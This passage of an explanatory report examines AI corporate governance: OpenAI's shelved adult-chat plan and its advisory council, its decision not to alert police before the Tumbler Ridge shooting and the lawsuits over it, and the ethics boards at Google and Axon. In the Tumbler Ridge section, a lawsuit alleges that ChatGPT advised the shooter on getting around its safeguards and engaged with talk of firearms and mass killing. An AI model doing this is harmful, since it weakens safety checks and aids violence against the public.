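| 25 March 2026 | OpenAI shelves the feature indefinitely after objections from staff and investors | The Financial Times; OpenAI confirms only that it is "on hold" |

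OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian column from 6 September, found that the erotic chat feature still had no launch date and that the old limits on erotic content still applied. OpenAI is not known to have launched it since.

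The council's advice can't explain this outcome by itself. OpenAI heard the objections in January and kept working on the feature for about two more months. According to Tangermann's account of the Journal report, it still hoped in March to launch within about a month. But OpenAI then said it needed research on emotional attachment, the first concern the members had raised. Their argument may have persuaded someone late, or it may have given OpenAI a respectable reason for a decision it had made on other grounds.

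Technical problems explain the delays better than they explain the final decision. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this selectively. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out. If this had been the only problem, OpenAI would presumably have kept its engineers working on it and postponed the launch again, but the company reconsidered whether to launch at all.

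The timing fits a commercial explanation. Within days, OpenAI also shut down its video app Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT, though the council had not objected to either. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) interprets the retreat as part of a move to drop risky consumer features and concentrate on business customers before selling shares to the public. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios he would look at the retreat first as "simply a pure business decision". Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors saw "relatively small upside" in erotic chat given the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

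Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, pointed to public pressure over children's safety and mental health, which had grown since Altman's announcement. This pressure is hard to separate from the investors' objection, because bad publicity was a large part of the risk they saw. That same week, OpenAI listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

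Commercial priorities are the best explanation for why OpenAI halted its plan for erotic chat in late March, after technical problems had delayed the feature. The council's advice probably mattered most once it was public. In January, one adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach" in a private briefing, and by March the phrase was in headlines that investors could read. Schuett and colleagues had predicted that an advisory board would have to rely on publicity. OpenAI's council published nothing itself, and its advice became public because people talked to a newspaper.

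### The council since then, and the ethicist on the staff

The council still formally exists. In April 2026 OpenAI told a European forum that the council guides its work, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme for children's online safety. In May, OpenAI credited the council with advice on the Trusted Contact feature. The council appears to have published nothing under its own name, and OpenAI hasn't said how often it meets. By June 2026 the company's page listed only the six members named above and no longer described a group of eight. OpenAI gave no reason there for the change, so any link to erotic chat would be a guess. At Axon, by contrast, most members of an earlier ethics board resigned publicly.

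OpenAI also had an in-house ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, its head of AI ethics. She had taught at Princeton and spent six years at Meta, where she built and led an AI ethics programme. She joined OpenAI in August 2025 and left at the end of July 2026, which the Financial Times made public on 10 August. According to *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, she worked on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. She was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist.

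Her reasons for leaving are not public, and no report links her to the dispute over adult mode. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) counts her departure among several prominent ones within weeks. OpenAI had not named a replacement when *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) appeared the next day. A company spokesperson said that no single person or team owns ethics at OpenAI, because several research teams build it into their work on the models.

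That arrangement has some advantages. A company can easily leave a lone ethicist out of a meeting, but it can't keep the researchers who train a model away from it. Employees can also learn of a plan before the company announces it, which the council apparently did not, though Altman's post surprised many employees too. But if no one person is responsible for ethics, nobody in particular has the job of objecting, and outsiders can ask only Altman why OpenAI set aside an ethical concern.

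### What an advisory council is for

OpenAI can argue that the council did the job it was set up to do. Its members improved the alerts that parents receive and told the company plainly what they thought of erotic chat. They are experts on risk, but psychologists alone should not decide how much risk an adult may take. A veto would have let eight researchers decide what hundreds of millions of adults could read, though they, like OpenAI, were not elected to police morals. It would also have let executives avoid responsibility by pointing to the council.

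Critics suspect that companies set up such councils for appearances. A November opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) dismissed OpenAI's safety efforts in general as "meaningless public relations gestures", though it did not discuss the council by name. The work on parental alerts suggests that this judgment is too broad. The criticism applies better to the plan for erotic chat, because OpenAI presented its new advisers to the public on the day Altman announced the plan and briefed them on it three months later, when it had already made its decision.

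OpenAI could have addressed much of this criticism without giving the council a veto. It could have consulted the members before Altman's post and answered their objections in writing in January. An answer on access by minors would have had to state what error rate the company was prepared to accept, and why.

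## The decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 some OpenAI employees wanted to tell the Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence, but the company banned the account instead. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. The employees who wanted to call the police had read the user's conversations, whereas the well-being council had judged OpenAI's plan for erotic chat from a briefing.

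A company makes a police referral when it tells the police about a user without being asked. Its referral threshold is the written test that the user's conversations must meet first. Much of the dispute over Tumbler Ridge is about whether Van Rootselaar's conversations met OpenAI's threshold and who had the final say on that.

### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canadian ministers on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" of the kind its threshold required.

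The Wall Street Journal revealed the internal argument, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarizes its findings. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some of them, who saw signs of possible real-world violence, urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. Management decided against it. The Decoder doesn't report how many of the employees wanted to contact the police, so it is unclear whether management overruled a majority.

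After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary admitted that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the information to the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding its safeguards and discussed firearms and mass killings with her. He also alleges that ChatGPT last messaged her on the day of the shooting, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. No court has tested these claims.

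Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. She injured 27 other people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, once it learned of the attack.

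### Whether the case met the threshold

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others." The test did not cover suicidal users, for whom OpenAI had a separate policy. O'Leary's letter instead refers to "credible and imminent planning." The difference could matter because someone who spends days describing shootings may be a serious risk without having revealed a plan.

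The employees who wanted a referral apparently thought the case met the spokeswoman's test. According to The Next Web, they saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is almost the wording of the test. Management looked at the same account and reached the opposite conclusion. The words "credible" and "imminent" are vague enough to allow both conclusions, especially when nobody has written down how soon an attack must be to count as imminent.

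The attack came eight months after the decision. If "imminent" means days or weeks, management may have correctly applied a bad rule. OpenAI later loosened the criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today, which fits this reading. If the reviewers were right that the case already met the criteria, then management misapplied the rule.

Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it was. Reviewers may have urged police referrals for other users who never hurt anyone, and newspapers would have no reason to report those cases. Without knowing how many there were, it is hard to tell how much weight the reviewers' alarm about Van Rootselaar deserved at the time.

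The ban is harder to defend as a response to danger. A lower bar for bans than for police reports makes sense, because a ban does OpenAI little harm and can be undone on appeal, while a police report can't be taken back. But a ban doesn't make a violent person less violent, and it mainly stops the company from seeing what that person writes. In this case it didn't even protect the company's own product, because she came back.

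### Who refused

OpenAI named no decision-maker in its letter to the ministers, and The Decoder's account of the Journal's report mentions only management. Victims and their families filed 30 new lawsuits in early September 2026, according to One News Page's *OpenAI Sued by Tumbler Ridge Shooting Victims* (2026). The suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies the claims.

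In a lawsuit filed on 21 September, British Columbia's government alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal.

Stacey's amended complaint of 8 December adds that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice. He alleges that worries about OpenAI's reputation and valuation influenced the decision. OpenAI had already denied this in a court motion a day or two earlier, saying that Altman was not involved and that the company was not trying to protect its valuation, its public image or a planned sale of shares.

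Some of these accounts could be true together. Lehane's team, alone or with other leaders, could have refused the referral without Altman hearing of it. Internal messages might show which accounts are true, if the lawsuits get far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them. The chat logs show what reviewers could read, but not who turned the reviewers down.

Responsibility for the decision depends on which account is right. If global affairs made the final decision, people who manage the company's relations with governments and the public decided whether a stranger was dangerous. If Altman refused the referral, he is accountable for it in the plain sense he described to Tucker Carlson three months later. If he never heard of the case, he could not have used his power to overrule his staff.

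Altman could also have influenced the decision without taking part in it. In May 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI made only 15 to 30 police referrals a year, and that investigators wanted to make more while lawyers and Altman stressed users' privacy. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) treats this wider dispute as a sign of internal dissent. If Altman was already stressing privacy by June 2025, a manager could have refused the referral believing that Altman wanted this.

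### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts about its referral criteria "several months ago", which was before the shooting. The company had since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without mentioning the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts had also begun to help with difficult cases.

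O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's first account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. So OpenAI might have reported her before February if, when it loosened the test, it had rechecked the users it had already banned for violence. In March, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the RCMP, and he said Altman had told him that reassessments had already started, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

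OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated flags are. These changes are voluntary, and the company can reverse them.

Altman apologised in a letter to the town dated 23 April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He did not mention that employees had recommended doing so, or set out any specific change of policy. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient". The province now alleges that Altman promised reforms and did not follow through. O'Leary's letter shows that OpenAI had announced some changes, so a court would have to determine what else Altman promised.

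OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, over 25 times the top of the Journal's earlier range. ChatGPT's user numbers grew by only about a quarter in the year to September, so OpenAI must be finding more cases, referring them more readily, or counting them differently.

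OpenAI wrote that these referrals were helping in "disrupting violent plots", but it gave no totals for arrests or charges and no breakdown by country. It linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about the farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

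In the same post, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first should appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has committed to publishing "relevant data" but not referral counts by country. It also announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person.

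### Who can overrule a refusal now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process. Software flags a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. The few cases that suggest serious harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The description leaves out who makes the final decision and what happens when an investigator recommends a referral and a manager refuses.

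OpenAI lets users appeal the loss of an account, but it has described no similar process for employees who think the company is about to ignore a user who may kill someone. It says its behavioural experts "help us assess difficult cases", which suggests their role is advisory. The Next Web concluded in April that the policy was still subject to the "same leadership override" as before, and nothing OpenAI has published since contradicts that.

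Altman and the board can presumably reverse a decision not to call the police if they hear about it, though it's unclear whether the board's Safety and Security Committee covers such decisions. The police and the Canadian government can't object, because they don't know the case exists.

OpenAI could keep the decision about which cases to refer to the police and still publish how many of its investigators' recommendations managers turn down. Two hundred referrals would suggest that managers usually follow the investigators' advice if the investigators had recommended 210, but if they had recommended 2,000, it would suggest that managers were overruling them as in the earlier dispute, and far more often.

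### What a lower threshold costs

A lower threshold catches more real attackers, but false alarms are an even bigger problem here than with suicidal users, because attackers are much rarer. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for ChatGPT. Suppose software flags 100,000 users a year for violent conversations, and ten of them will attack someone unless somebody intervenes. Reviewers can apply a strict, medium or loose threshold.

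| Threshold | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Harmless users referred | Referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 20 (1 in 5,000) | 1 in 11 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 | 200 (1 in 500) | 1 in 41 |
| Loose | 8 | 2 | 2,000 (1 in 50) | 1 in 251 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one adds three attackers and 180 harmless people to those referred to the police, or 60 harmless people for each additional attacker. Moving from medium to loose also adds three attackers, but with 1,800 more harmless people, or 600 for each. If only one of the 100,000 were a real attacker, the loose threshold would still refer about 2,000 harmless people.

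Whether 60 or 600 is too many depends on what the police do next. Most people would accept 600 cases of an officer checking a few records and making a phone call to stop one school shooting, but they might not accept 600 armed visits to the homes of people in distress. A police force that receives thousands of weak tips will also give each one less attention, so it would miss some of the attackers in the loose row even after they were referred.

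The calculation counts only the conversation as evidence, so it understates what a referral can achieve. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, which OpenAI had no reason to know. The police can combine a tip with weapons records, previous calls to an address and reports from other companies, so a conversation that proves little on its own may still be worth passing on.

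Lowering the threshold for referral is also different from improving reviewers' judgment. Reviewers who read a user's messages over weeks, with help from someone who understands how people approach violence, may find more attackers without referring more harmless people. OpenAI says it has done both, but the total of 200 referrals doesn't show which change contributed more. Records of what happened after the referrals would help, but they could never fill in the table exactly, because nobody can be sure that a person stopped by the police would have acted.

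### The case for privacy

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) responded to the shooting by arguing that AI companies should be more open about their practices, and that more reports to the police are not the answer. There are good reasons for his caution. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, including violent thoughts that frighten them. If they expect to be reported, some will stop talking, and those who are dangerous may move to a product that nobody monitors. OpenAI's lawyers say that after ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar a series of cautious answers, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

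A referral also avoids the checks that apply when the state asks for private messages. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments asked for the content of users' data 146 times in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. Governments have to justify such requests, and OpenAI can check whether the requests are lawful. When OpenAI volunteers information, as it did more than 200 times in the following three months, it alone decides whether the intrusion is justified.

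In the Brazilian case, the farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies could matter to the farmer's defence, because it is hard to tell whether a message was a threat, a fantasy or an answer to a question without seeing what came before it. But if the accusation is true, the referral may have saved an eight-year-old's life.

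Privacy is a weaker argument against calling the police in the Tumbler Ridge case than it is in general. OpenAI's employees had already read Van Rootselaar's messages, and the company's policy allowed them to break confidentiality when a user threatened others, so the disagreement was about when a threat justified doing so. Transparency would help outsiders judge that threshold. If OpenAI had published in 2025 that it made only a few dozen referrals a year, someone might have asked why, although the total would not have alerted the RCMP to Van Rootselaar.

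### Canada's response

Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. He complained that they had brought no "substantial new safety protocols", and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would regulate if the company did not change. O'Leary's letter followed within two days. Altman then met Solomon and Eby.

In *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026), who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University, described these meetings as an attempt to offer internal changes in place of government oversight. Bélisle-Pipon had a point that control stayed with the company. The government obtained promises within days, but in April Canada still had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they found. Solomon said that OpenAI's commitments "do not go far enough". By then two federal departments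 had formed a joint task force to review how AI companies report threats.

In June the government introduced a bill that would hold chatbot providers liable for harms (McLauchlan, 2026, *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide*). Liability gives a company a reason to take warnings seriously before anyone orders it to. But if a company has to pay for every attacker it misses and nothing for the harmless people it reports, it will prefer a loose threshold for reporting users, even if the police can't handle all the reports.

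British Columbia chose to sue. Eby had at first avoided asking what was in the chat logs so as not to compromise the RCMP's investigation. The province later asked OpenAI for the logs and the company refused, according to the provincial attorney general, Niki Sharma, quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have found and done in June 2025, which OpenAI's records can't establish.

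### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

Victims and their families have brought dozens of cases in California and at least one in British Columbia. OpenAI first asked the federal court to dismiss many of the Californian claims so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported OpenAI's argument that the shooting raised questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Sharma replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to call the police.

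On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to let OpenAI keep the quoted conversations entirely secret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) lists the company's three reasons: the RCMP's investigation, a US law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley found none sufficient. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She allowed redactions for practical guidance on weapons and for the names of third parties, and postponed a ruling on the complete logs.

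A few days later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Its lawyers contrasted the company with a psychotherapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person". The comparison comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, a 1970s case.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but soon released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months after the session.

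Her parents sued. People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but courts make exceptions for certain relationships. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient was one of them, and that patient confidentiality gives way when the public is in danger. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

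A dissenting judge, William Clark, objected that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists, who are poor at predicting violence, would have too many people locked up. Both objections have since come up about chatbots. California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985, so that therapists could be liable only if a patient had communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

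OpenAI can distinguish itself from Poddar's psychologist in two ways. First, a therapist knows the patient, is trained to assess danger and accepts professional duties in return for the patient's trust, while OpenAI has around a billion weekly users and personally knows almost none of them. Second, OpenAI argues that there was no identifiable victim, because more than 10,000 of Van Rootselaar's messages contained no reference to her old school or to any plaintiff. If so, OpenAI could hardly have warned the people she later killed.

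The plaintiffs, though, fault OpenAI for not calling the police, who can investigate a threat without knowing whom it endangers. They can also argue that the court in Tarasoff considered what the psychologist knew and could do, and that OpenAI's reviewers knew a good deal by June 2025. The company employed people to assess violent users, and some of them had seen the danger.

If a company's duty to report depended on what its reviewers know, the company could reduce its liability by reviewing fewer conversations. A legislature could address this by requiring review as well as reporting, but a judge deciding a single lawsuit would find that harder.

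Some of the claims don't depend on a duty to warn. The victims and their families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, saying that ChatGPT itself helped her. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. These numbers support its claim that the safeguards often worked. They also mean that its software repeatedly detected problems in her messages, and the company will have to explain why that did not lead anyone to her second account.

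The court has scheduled a hearing on the motion to dismiss for 11 February 2027. British Columbia is seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the case survives and the court grants the order, a judge would have some control over when the company calls the police.

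## Outside ethics boards at Google and Axon

Google and Axon appointed outside ethics boards years before OpenAI did. Google's board lasted nine days in 2019. Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, consulted its ethics board for four years and followed some of its advice, until most of the members resigned in 2022.

### Google's nine-day council

In June 2018, after employees protested against a military contract to analyse drone footage, Google published its AI Principles. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider the hardest questions that arose under the principles. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples.

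Five of the eight members were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the AI researchers Joanna Bryson and De Kai, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. William Burns was a former US deputy secretary of state. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that worked on automation for the energy and defence industries. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

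On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter asking the company to remove James because of her public positions on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. They argued that badly designed AI does most harm to people who are already marginalised, and that her appointment let someone hostile to those people advise on it. More than 2,000 employees signed within days. Acquisti had already withdrawn, writing that the council was not the right forum for his work. Floridi stayed but publicly called James's appointment a serious mistake.

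On 4 April Google closed the council before it had met, explaining that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted."

Google had reason to include a conservative, since its products affect people of all political views and a council made up only of people its employees like would be a weak check on the company. But Google chose all the members itself and announced them as a finished list. The formation committee suggested by Schuett and colleagues might have helped, because somebody could have raised the objection to James before her name was public. After that, Google could only defend her, drop her or close the council.

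A council without James would probably have survived, but it would have had little influence. Its eight members had other jobs, and Google planned only four meetings over the rest of 2019. Walker's announcement didn't commit the company to bringing particular decisions to the council or to answering its recommendations. Google, not the members, would publish the report on their discussions. The remit was also very wide. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the council's recommendations were meant for other companies and researchers as well as Google. Even if the council had worked well, it is hard to say which Google decision it could have changed.

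### How Axon's board worked

Axon's board survived a similar attack when it began. In April 2018, 42 civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to the new board that real-time face recognition on body cameras was categorically unethical. They warned that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it gave a central role to people from the most heavily policed communities. Axon had invited people from such groups to join, but most had declined.

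The board printed the letter in full in its first report and conceded that its membership was not diverse enough. Axon had picked the first members. Members then suggested later ones, and the existing board ratified them. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had signed the letter, eventually joined. It probably also helped that the protest came from outside the company, whereas Google's executives faced one from their own employees.

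The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's working rules in unusual detail. The board then had eleven members, including former police chiefs, lawyers, computer scientists and a community organiser. It advised Axon but did not approve products. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended.

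The board wrote operating principles in which Axon promised to let it discuss any new technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and to consult it before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. Axon also promised to give the board information about the company's algorithms, the data behind them and possible misuse. Employees who thought Axon was breaking these promises could go to a manager outside the AI team's chain of command or to a board member who served as ombudsperson.

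Members of Axon's ethics board signed non-disclosure agreements, which put off some of the civil rights advocates Axon had invited. The agreements kept products under development secret but let members speak freely once Axon had made a product public. In return, members could put detailed questions to engineers, and the board reported that Axon had never refused it information. But at first presentations took up much of each meeting, and in one case members learned of a product's development shortly before they had to discuss it. Axon responded by sending briefings in advance and by paying the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board.

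### The advice against face recognition

The board first gave public advice in June 2019, when it recommended that Axon not develop face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. Members had considered three relatively mild uses: identifying a driver without a licence, finding a missing person whose family had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. Each was more complicated than they had expected. Most open warrants in the United States, for example, are for minor offences, so a system used to enforce warrants would mostly catch people who pose little danger.

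Axon's board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable on body cameras, which move and often film in poor light. The technology also made more errors with women, young people and people of colour. The board declined to discuss "accuracy" as a single figure because the number of false or missed matches it would tolerate depended on the use. When police are looking for a suspect, a false match could lead an officer who expects violence to confront an innocent person.

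Axon agreed the same day. Smith said the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. He mentioned technical limitations as well as ethical concerns.

This was a success for the board, though the advice was fairly easy to follow. Axon told the board that no one at the company was then working on putting face matching into a product. Axon did give up a chance at future income, since NPR (2018) had reported that face recognition could help it sell profitable software subscriptions as cameras became cheaper, but the technology did not yet work well.

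The board also influenced products that Axon was building. Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that Axon adopted nearly all the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, a system that includes a licence-plate reader. Members later said their advice had led to the withdrawal of a tool for collecting evidence from social media, but acknowledged that Axon had rejected other recommendations.

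### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it planned to build ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of deliberation. The best argument for ION was that a Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer facing an armed person often has to use a gun instead. A drone could fire the Taser from close range while the officer stayed back, and the person might live. All twelve board members took this benefit seriously.

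Axon's ethics board decided to consider only a pilot for that situation, which its members designed themselves before voting on it. A human would always control the weapon, and a supervisor would have to confirm that each shot was lawful before the Taser could fire. Police forces would need permission from legislators and would have to publish video of each use. Axon would disable the drones of any customer that misused them.

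Members of Axon's board worried that police would use force more often if they could do it remotely. Axon paid for a review of the research on ordinary Tasers, which found only three studies that could provide evidence of cause and effect. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns. In Britain, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, though more aggressive officers may have been the first to volunteer to carry them. A study in Las Vegas suggested the opposite, but it used a training exercise in which nobody was in danger.

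In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the meeting, told The Record in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that some members could not trust about 18,000 American police agencies, which vary greatly in quality, to use it well.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company would go ahead with Taser drones and present them as an answer to school shootings, a use the board had never considered. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that the members had about 48 hours to respond. The board had not yet explained its vote to Axon. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman says he "begged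 Rick not to go public".

Smith announced the plan on 2 June. Axon would place drones in schools and other public buildings in advance, and human operators would use live camera feeds to find a gunman. He hoped to have a complete system ready in 2024. The press release mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words in.

Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected to the surveillance the plan would require, to what looked like "trading on the tragedy", and to Axon's failure to consult them about it. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser who had voted for the pilot, also resigned, so she at least was objecting to the school plan rather than to Axon's refusal to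 follow the majority.

### Smith's reply

Smith said he had gone public to broaden the discussion. He denied exploiting the shootings and said there were easier ways to make money. He also explained why he had never given the board power over the company. Axon makes tools for police, and he had deliberately filled the board with people sceptical of them. If the board had "governing rights", he wrote, he would have to balance it with members more favourable to law enforcement, which would defeat its purpose.

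This is a good argument against a veto, and it resembles the case against letting OpenAI's well-being council decide what adults may read. But the members who resigned wanted Axon to keep its promise to consult them, and weren't asking for a veto.

Whether Axon broke that promise depends on how one reads it. Smith insisted that the drone was still an idea and not a product, so the commitment to consult before a launch arguably didn't apply yet. Axon had also been discussing armed drones with the board for a year. But it had separately promised the board a chance to discuss risky technology while the company was still considering it. The school plan differed from ION in the location, the people at risk and the amount of surveillance. Two days was too little time to discuss it properly, so Axon defeated the purpose of its rules even if it technically followed them.

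Axon paused the project as the nine left. Smith conceded that Axon had acted fast out of a "passion for finding new solutions" to mass shootings, Police Magazine reported.

### What Axon did next

In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found in 2023 that Axon's website had no reports or operating principles from the new council and no longer had the old board's reports. Axon declined to make council members available for interviews and did not directly answer whether they were advising on armed drones.

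Smith presented drone technology again at a company conference in January 2023. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for security forces. In September Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale. Its wider interest in drones has since grown. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reports a deal centred on drones that respond to emergencies rather than armed drones.

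Axon held back from face recognition until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras. About 50 officers wore the cameras, and the software looked for roughly 7,000 people on two watch lists. Officers were not told of matches during the trial, and staff reviewed them later at the station. Smith said publicly that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and called the trial early research, according to the Associated Press.

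In 2019 Axon's board said it might reconsider face recognition if the technology became far more reliable and worked equally well for everyone. In 2025 Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman said the company should publish its evaluations. He and his colleagues might have accepted a limited trial after seeing the evaluations, but the board no longer existed to check whether Axon had met the 2019 conditions.

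Public bodies provided some review instead. The city's police commission raised no objection to the trial in September 2025. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day they announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* quotes her view that there is "no exception in the act for pilots". The police maintained that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her permission.

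### Why Axon followed one recommendation and not the other

Early consultation helped in 2019, because Axon had not yet built a face-matching product that it would have had to abandon on the board's advice. But early consultation can't explain the whole difference, because the board also heard about ION early and had about a year to study it before voting. Only the school plan reached the members late.

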